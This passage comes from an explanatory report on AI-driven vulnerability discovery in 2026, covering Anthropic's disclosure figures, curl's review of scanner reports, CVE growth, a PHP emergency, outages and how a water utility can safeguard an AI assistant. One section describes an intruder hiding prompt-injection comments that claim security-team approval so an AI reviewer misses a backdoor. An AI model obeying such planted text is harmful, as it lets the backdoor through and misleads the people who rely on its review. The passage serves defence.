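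describes the 5,276 entries as validated, although Anthropic sent many of them to maintainers without an outside check.

The number of fixes is uncertain. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 findings for which maintainers have released a patch, but the ledger has only 217 entries marked as fixed. Together with the 4,866 entries marked as reported, that makes 5,083, only four fewer than the number of findings Anthropic says it has reported. The other 412 patched findings are therefore probably still marked as reported in the ledger.

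The trend also depends on which figure is used. The next table combines the candidate totals with the May patch count from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). It also includes June and September figures from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and an earlier analysis by Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher.

| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked fixed in the ledger |
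|---|---|---|---|
| Late May to early June | 23,019 | 97 | 27 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 629 | 217 |

VulnCheck concludes that maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws between September and November, but the dashboard shows 208. Even 208 is small compared with the 5,087 findings reported, of which 12.4% now have a patch.

In Anthropic's ledger, a "duplicate" is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also treats the 1,654 duplicates as flaws that other people found first while Anthropic was holding on to them. Anthropic says it found many duplicates among its reports before the November update and stopped counting them. The number of duplicates therefore rose from two in September because of a clean-up, although maintainers had already received some of the repeated reports. A withdrawn entry may be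 a mistake, a flaw that was already known, or one that Anthropic replaced after editing its details.

### What the 94.2% measures

Six outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings, about 17% of the candidates, and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic reports this as a true-positive rate of 94.2%.

The rate is a poor guide to the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to findings it considers serious and the reviewed ones aren't a random sample. The rate for the whole collection could be anywhere from 16%, if all the unreviewed candidates were false, to 99%, if all were real. The dashboard doesn't provide enough information to work out the actual figure.

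"True positive" here also includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker normally cannot reach the faulty code. The rate also does not describe what most maintainers received. Of the 5,087 reported findings, 3,225 (63%) went straight to maintainers without the firms' review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

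The Times Leader editorial states that Project Glasswing found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic independently found thousands more. The editorial doesn't explain who verified the flaws or how. This count is separate from the 37,966 candidates in Anthropic's open-source search, so the two figures shouldn't be added or compared. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws partners find and quietly fix in their own software don't appear in Anthropic's ledger, so outsiders can't check them.

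### The curl review

Curl is a data-transfer tool built into very many programs and devices, and its maintainers are unusually open about reported flaws. Their first experience with Mythos, in May 2026, was disappointing. Of five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real, low-severity vulnerability.

Curl still had many flaws after that result. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI vulnerability search, reports that the news prompted a wave of research and that a later curl release fixed 18 CVEs, more than any earlier release. AISLE found six of the 18. By November, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl that year.

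In October, Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects for vulnerabilities at their maintainers' request and leaves the maintainers to check the findings. The curl project joined and received 45 vulnerability reports on 5 November. In an interim count of 34 published reports, the maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet judged the other nine.

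In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, gives the final result for all 45 reports. He and his team confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 reports as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

By this count, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's 94.2%. Only 11% identified a vulnerability, so the success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Anthropic hadn't claimed the flaws were serious; it rated 44 low severity and one medium. Curl's maintainers had also recently become stricter about what they call a vulnerability, so the 11% might have been higher a year earlier.

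Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they classify bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily. They included tests that reproduced the problem and often a patch, but someone usually still had to work through a very long text and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still pending when he published his review. He thinks curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

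Other projects report better results. HotHardware writes that the internet company Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find about 2,000 bugs, with a lower false-positive rate than human testers. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) describes a Chrome update in which Google fixed far more flaws than a year earlier. Cornelißen runs KIberschutz, a small service that uses AI to search for vulnerabilities and checks every finding by hand before reporting it.

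| Software | Reported result | Who judged the findings |
|---|---|---|
| curl, November 2026 | 45 reports: 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs | curl's maintainers |
| Firefox 150 | 271 flaws fixed | Mozilla |
| Chrome, July 2026 | 433 flaws fixed, against 11 a year earlier; Google found 401 itself | Google |
| Cloudflare's systems | About 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical | Cloudflare |
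| 15 open-source projects | 120 findings, 80% fixed | KIberschutz, then the maintainers |

Mozilla, Google and Cloudflare searched their own software, so their engineers could discard bad candidates before anyone counted them and fix the rest without waiting for volunteers. Curl published its rejections too, which makes its result look worse but more informative. KIberschutz's figures come from its founder, but they suggest that checking reports carefully before sending them makes a fix more likely.

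### Slow checking or weak findings

The number of fixes may be small because people are too slow to process good findings. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report them. The outside firms have confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports have gone to maintainers by that route. Even allowing for duplicates, thousands of confirmed bugs seem to be waiting. According to the ledger, maintainers also appear to have received more than half of the reports after early September, which left many of them less than two months to write a patch before the November count.

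The maintainers are also short of time. In May, Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that he was spending almost all his days on security reports, checking each claim, writing the patch and explaining the flaw to the public. According to HotHardware, some open-source developers asked Anthropic to report its findings more slowly.

The other explanation is that many findings aren't worth fixing quickly. In September, Garrity compared findings that had severity ratings from both Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck has also linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic, but it has found evidence of exploitation for only two of them.

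The exploitation figure is weak evidence of low value, because attackers can't easily use a flaw that its finder keeps private until a patch exists. A successful programme should therefore produce a low number. Some flaws in the ledger were clearly dangerous. One in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker forge the certificates of a bank's website.

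Slow checking explains much of the gap between candidates and fixes, because most candidates have never reached a maintainer. It doesn't explain the exaggerated severity ratings or the results for curl, where the maintainers judged every report within weeks. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders need to judge its claims. The ledger will gradually supply these details as waiting periods end. A more useful test would be for the outside firms to review a random sample of the 83% of candidates that are still unchecked, to estimate their quality.

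### More than 100,000 CVEs

The CVE catalogue grew unusually fast in 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries by 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. CVE.ICU's total for all of 2025 was 48,150. The 2026 total also exceeded the forecasts of FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS. FIRST's initial median forecast was about 59,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), and in June it raised its estimate to about 66,000.

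Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in CVEs to AI search. Anthropic's 442 CVEs are about 0.5% of the year's total, so the rest of the AI-driven increase must come from many other researchers and companies. Help Net Security also points out that there is more software to search, and that GitHub and VulnCheck have expanded their cataloguing and added old flaws that previously had no entry.

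A new entry in the catalogue records that someone found a flaw, which may have been in the program for 20 years. Software can therefore become safer while the catalogue grows, provided the makers fix the flaws and users install the fixes, which can take months. The catalogue also omits many flaws in companies' private systems and most flaws in the small programs that employees now have AI assistants write for a single task.

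Figures on actual attacks are a better measure of danger, but they conflict. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers use a stable share of flaws, about 1.4%. If the share is stable and the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws should also have doubled, from roughly 670 to 1,400. But on the Open Source Security podcast (August 2026), Garrity discussed VulnCheck's finding that this number wasn't growing, and Business Standard found no rise in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws.

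Part of the difference may be timing, since those two reports cover only the first half of the year or a little more. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2026, but the list can include flaws published years earlier, so dividing that number by this year's CVEs doesn't give the share of this year's flaws that attackers have used. The speed of attacks is more worrying. Clubic reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

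The growth means the utility gets more alerts from its dependency scanner even if its software stays the same. The utility can't tell from the number of CVEs whether the gateway is safer than last year.

### Searching for deliberate backdoors

A language model has one advantage over an ordinary static analyser when looking for a backdoor, because it can analyse what a line of code is for. It might detect that the "maintenance" account in the gateway's code can read every document and that nothing else in the program explains why. But the method that makes AI search reliable for memory errors doesn't help here, because the extra account causes no crash and the code doesn't show whether the utility approved it.

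The published results give little reason to expect that searches for ordinary flaws will also expose backdoors. None of the 95 CVE entries that Anthropic lists describes a deliberate backdoor. The flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge were deliberate, but DARPA made them look like mistakes, and the systems could confirm them by triggering an error.

In early 2026 the software company Quesma ran a more direct test, called BinaryAudit. It hid backdoors in compiled programs and asked language models to find them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found about half. Models also reported backdoors in clean programs, which is a serious problem because real backdoors are so rare. Newer models may do better, but Quesma told the models to look for a backdoor, which is easier than noticing one during a general review.

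An intruder can test the backdoored code on the same model beforehand, as with a static analyser. The model also reads comments in the code, so an intruder can use them for prompt injection, for instance by claiming that the security team has approved the extra account.

The model also needs the right files, because neither XZ's nor LiteLLM's public repository contained the whole backdoor. The utility could therefore give a model the differences between a package and its source, or between a new version and the one the utility already uses, and ask what each change is for.

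## Scanning, patching and isolation in operational networks

The utility can scan or restart its assistant at any time, because at worst the technicians will have to search the ticket system by hand for an hour. The controllers at its pumping stations need more care, because a scan can crash an old controller and an update usually means restarting a device that keeps water moving. Many known flaws in a plant therefore stay unpatched for months, and the operators have to decide which ones can wait.

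### How a scan can stop a machine

A network scanner sends messages to every address and uses the replies to identify which devices exist and what software they run. Office computers cope with this easily. A PLC reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs in a cycle that repeats many times a second. Older models have little memory, and their makers often tested the network software only with expected messages. A burst of unfamiliar requests can delay the cycle or crash the controller. Many industrial protocols also have no login, so a badly chosen test message can change a setting.

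Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, described several accidents in a 2005 guide to testing control systems. During a ping sweep, which sends a message to each network address to check for a device, a robotic arm nearly three metres long swung through half a circle, though nobody was within its reach. Another ping sweep froze a control system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. Consultants testing a gas company's office network strayed into its SCADA system and locked it up, so the company could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

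Engineers at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, ran ordinary security scanners against controllers from several makers, and some crashed. Newer controllers are sturdier, but plants keep equipment for decades, so the utility can't assume that its own would survive a scan.

Two other methods are gentler. In passive monitoring, a network switch copies the plant's traffic to a separate machine, which analyses it without sending anything. In a configuration review, a person or program reads saved controller settings, firewall rules and equipment lists.

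| Method | What it can find | What it can miss | Risk to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active scanning | Silent devices, open services, software versions | Devices that are off or behind another device | Crashes, delays, changed settings |
| Passive monitoring | Which devices communicate, unexpected connections, some versions | Silent devices, and versions that never appear in the traffic | Very low if the switch has capacity to spare |
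| Configuration review | Exact versions, accounts, permitted connections that nobody has used yet | Undocumented devices, changes since the last backup | None to the process, but the collected files are valuable to a thief |

The utility should start with the configuration review and passive monitoring, which would provide most of its equipment list. It can then scan a spare controller on a workbench, and scan live devices only during planned downtime with an operator present. NIST's guide to OT security also urges caution with active scans. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly recommend testing AI systems first on test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the plant.

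### Choosing what to fix

Finding a flaw is often easier than fixing it. The north station may have only two maintenance windows a year, when operators can stop the pump without cutting off customers. Before a window, the controller's maker has to confirm that the update works with the station's program, and the utility has to test the update and keep a copy of the old version.

Even office networks can't keep up with every update. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July 2026 monthly release, and that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws found with Anthropic's Mythos. A small utility can't hire contractors on that scale.

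Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting associate director for vulnerability management, told a conference on 28 October 2026 that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored", MeriTalk reports. He advised US agencies to concentrate on internet-facing systems and on flaws that attackers are known to have used. An organisation that follows this advice needs an accurate equipment list. Gazlay also wants suppliers to provide software bills of materials (SBOMs).

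CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list helps with the second group. CISA adds a flaw when it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. The list is short enough for a small team to check, but a flaw appears on it only after someone has discovered an attack that used it.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by FIRST, estimates every day how likely attackers are to use each CVE in the next 30 days. If a CVE's score stays at 2% for six months, the chance of exploitation over that period is about 11%, by the same calculation as for the 300 packages. This is the chance of an attack anywhere in the world, not at the utility. The estimate also relies on observed attacks, so it is little help in predicting what an intruder interested in one particular plant will do.

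Neither KEV nor EPSS measures physical consequences. The utility has to add those itself, as in this example with invented flaws and scores:

| Flaw in | CVSS | On KEV | EPSS | Possible result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' web portal, open to the internet | 7.5 | Yes | 60% | Intruder enters the ticket system | Update today or switch it off |
| Assistant's gateway, on the office network | 8.1 | No | 4% | Theft of the index and keys | Update this week |
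| North station's controller, inside the OT network | 8.8 | No | 0.5% | Pump stops or a tank overflows | Block the affected service now, update at the next window |
| Meeting-room display, on a separate network | 9.8 | No | 0.3% | Wrong room bookings | Leave for a routine update |

The flaw with the highest CVSS score comes last. Attackers are unlikely to target the controller's flaw, but the possible damage justifies adding a firewall rule immediately.

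### Whether ignored flaws stay harmless

Critics of this approach point out that attackers can now build exploits much faster. An experienced person used to need weeks or months, but AI models can do it in hours, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. A flaw that is safe to ignore one day might therefore be dangerous the next. Gazlay's own speech supports this objection, since he said his team had used a leading AI model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only stop a program, into one that let an attacker run commands.

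Others doubt that faster exploits will lead to many more break-ins. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, told Reuters that the flaws AI models find tend to be exotic and hard to exploit. That matches his experience with curl, but curl is an unusually well-tested program.

Gazlay's advice remains sound for a flaw that an attacker can't reach, because developing an exploit sooner doesn't create a path to the device. The advice is weaker for an exposed system whose flaw merely looks hard to exploit. The utility should therefore check the flaws it has postponed patching against KEV and EPSS every day, which can be automated, and have a way to block attacks on each one ready.

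A block is often necessary because repairs are often slow or incomplete. Verizon's 2025 breach report examined a group of exploited flaws in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of them during the year, and the median repair took 32 days. Many repairs would still have been in time, given the 2026 median of 80 days before a flaw's first known use, but the flaws in PHP left almost no time for repair.

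### The PHP emergency

PHP, a programming language, runs on the servers of about 70% of websites whose language is known. Its developers had seen signs of a memory flaw in 2024, but they knew of no practical attack, gave other problems priority and could not agree on a repair, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a Japanese trade report. On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security company Calif separately reported that attackers could use the flaw to run commands on a server without logging in. PHP's developers had misjudged how difficult the flaw was to exploit, and they needed another 71 days to release the fix.

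PHP's developers had planned to publish the patched version on 22 October, but the CVE numbers leaked two days earlier and they brought the release forward by a day. According to the PHP Foundation's account, relayed in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), Calif also accidentally published a video of a working attack, and the software supplier Chainguard released patched images more than six hours early. Attackers could compare these images with the old version to locate the flaw while most users still had no patch to install.

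Gulf News' *Websites across Europe taken down as PHP flaws spark alarm* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised organisations that could not update immediately to consider taking affected systems offline. Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reports that the Dutch digital identity service DigiD and the websites of Belgium's foreign ministry went offline, although Belgium's cyber security centre had recorded no attacks on Belgian sites.

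Three weeks later, attackers had made millions of attempts, but only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, mainly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* attributes the low number partly to the difficulty of the attack, which requires knowing how the target's build of PHP arranges its memory. Some experts therefore think the alarm was exaggerated. But the shutdowns and hurried updates also removed many targets, and some victims may not have noticed a break-in, so the low count doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had waited.

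Many organisations also struggled to confirm that they were safe. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that version numbers were unreliable and that external scans both flagged safe systems and missed vulnerable ones. Repair was harder because 73% of PHP installations ran old versions that no longer received support, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The PHP team's news page, *PHP 8.6.0 RC5 available for testing* (2026), lists settings that block some forms of the attack but warns that only an update fully fixes the problem.

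If the utility's supplier portal ran on PHP, the utility could easily have switched it off for a day, because suppliers could have phoned instead. If a tank gauge inside the OT network had a PHP status page, the utility could have blocked access to the page and left the gauge running. Updating the portal would not have undone an earlier theft, so the utility should also have replaced any passwords stored on the portal's server.

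### The November outages

In November 2026 a series of failures hit large US organisations, and several officials blamed hurried security updates. Senator Mark Warner said that organisations were under pressure to fix many flaws at once because of AI-driven discoveries. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber security official, suspected the same cause at the NSA. The organisations' own statements support this explanation much less. Most of the statements below come from Associated Press reporting in WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), and the cause given for the failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) comes from STL.News' *Three Major Outages* (2026).

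| Organisation | Date | Cause it gave | Evidence of a hurried security update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12 November | Hidden defect in a fix from July, extra traffic, reduced capacity | Contradicted by the slow rollout |
| FAA | 13 November | Excess traffic and unstable old equipment | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Software bug affecting internal hardware | None |
| Apple | 17 November | Internal update | Unclear, since the update's purpose is unknown |
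| NSA | 17 November | Scheduled routine maintenance | A statement by the director of national intelligence |

The NSA is the most likely candidate. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some NSA systems had failed to restart properly after the PHP updates, according to HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*. The agency itself has mentioned only maintenance.

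Microsoft had introduced its faulty fix gradually over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026), the company said its load tests had mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the defect was worse on newer machines. A slow rollout is still sensible, but it can't expose a defect that appears only under conditions that haven't yet occurred.

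Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, is a clearer example of haste. On 5 December 2025 it changed a security tool to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular package for building web pages. The change reached data centres in hundreds of cities at once and caused an outage that affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare promises to roll out such configuration changes in stages, as it already did with new software.

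A failed update could be harder for the utility to reverse. Microsoft's engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the repair, restart it again and return it to use, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). If a controller doesn't restart, an engineer may need to drive to the station. The utility should update one of two interchangeable pumps first and run it through a busy day before updating the other.

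### Limiting the damage from a missed flaw

Choosing updates carefully doesn't protect against an unreported flaw or a backdoor that arrives in an update. The utility can prepare for both by limiting what an intruder could do from inside the assistant.

| Measure | Use in the assistant | Would stop | Would not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way transfer | The historian sends readings to a copy on the office side | An intruder in the gateway from reaching a pump through this link | Theft of the copied readings |
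| Least privilege | The tool's login can only read pressure and flow | A planted instruction from changing records through the tool | A leak of documents the technician may read |
| Short-lived credentials | The gateway's keys expire after an hour | Use of a stolen key the next day | Malware that remains and steals each new key |
| Outbound allow-list | The gateway can contact only the model's provider | A backdoored package from sending keys to an unknown server | A leak through the provider or a technician's browser |
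| Human approval | A technician confirms every change to a ticket | A planted instruction from closing a safety ticket unnoticed | A false answer that the technician believes |
| Manual mode | Staff can work from tickets and paper diagrams | An assistant failure from halting repairs | Theft that has already happened |

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to push data out of the OT network so that an AI system needs no lasting access to it. In practice, a machine inside the plant sends new readings every few minutes, and the firewall rejects any connection that starts on the office side. A data diode physically prevents data from travelling back, because it has a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other.

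The agencies also recommend sending the AI system only the features or summaries it needs, through an intermediate store that logs what passes through. The assistant could probably diagnose the north pump from one-minute averages, without the controller's configuration. Sending less data reduces what a thief could take later. But a one-way link protects only its own path. An engineer who carries an update into the plant on a USB stick bypasses the link, and so does a supplier's device whose built-in AI needs the internet. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore tell operators to ask whether a product can work without a continuous connection and to insist on being able to switch off its AI features.

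Least privilege works best when it covers the data as well as the login. The agencies advise against giving sensitive data to externally hosted AI models. The utility could leave the network diagrams out of the index or use a model on its own server for them. Technicians would lose some convenience, but a successful prompt injection could not leak diagrams the assistant had never received.

Automatic expiry protects against the misuse of forgotten keys. If LiteLLM's leaked master key had expired after a week, it would have been useless months before the October attack, though expiry would not have helped against an attacker who found the key on the first day.

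An outbound allow-list on the gateway would not prevent a leak like EchoLeak, so the utility has to restrict the technicians' browsers too. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend recording how much data each machine sends and under which identity, and giving the AI system its own identity in the logs. With these records, the utility could notice if a gateway that normally sends a few megabytes a day suddenly sent two gigabytes at night, but it could not notice a single password hidden in an ordinary request to the provider.

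Human approval protects the plant only if the person approving has independent information. The agencies want people involved before an AI system takes active control of equipment, and they say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The utility's assistant only gives advice, but a backdoored model could still cause harm by misleading a technician who approves every step. The agencies suggest checking AI output against other sensors or human senses. If the assistant labels a vibration alarm on the north pump harmless, the technician should check the pump with a handheld vibration meter before restarting it.

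For systems that use AI in the process itself, CISA and ASD's ACSC call for a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to do so. The utility's pumps already run without the assistant, so its fallback mainly depends on preparing staff. They need current diagrams that they can open without the assistant, and practice in using them, since the agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode manual skills. The utility could switch the assistant off for one day every few months and have technicians diagnose that day's faults by hand. The shift supervisor could then disconnect the gateway as soon as news of a backdoored package arrives, without first finding out whether the utility installed the bad version.
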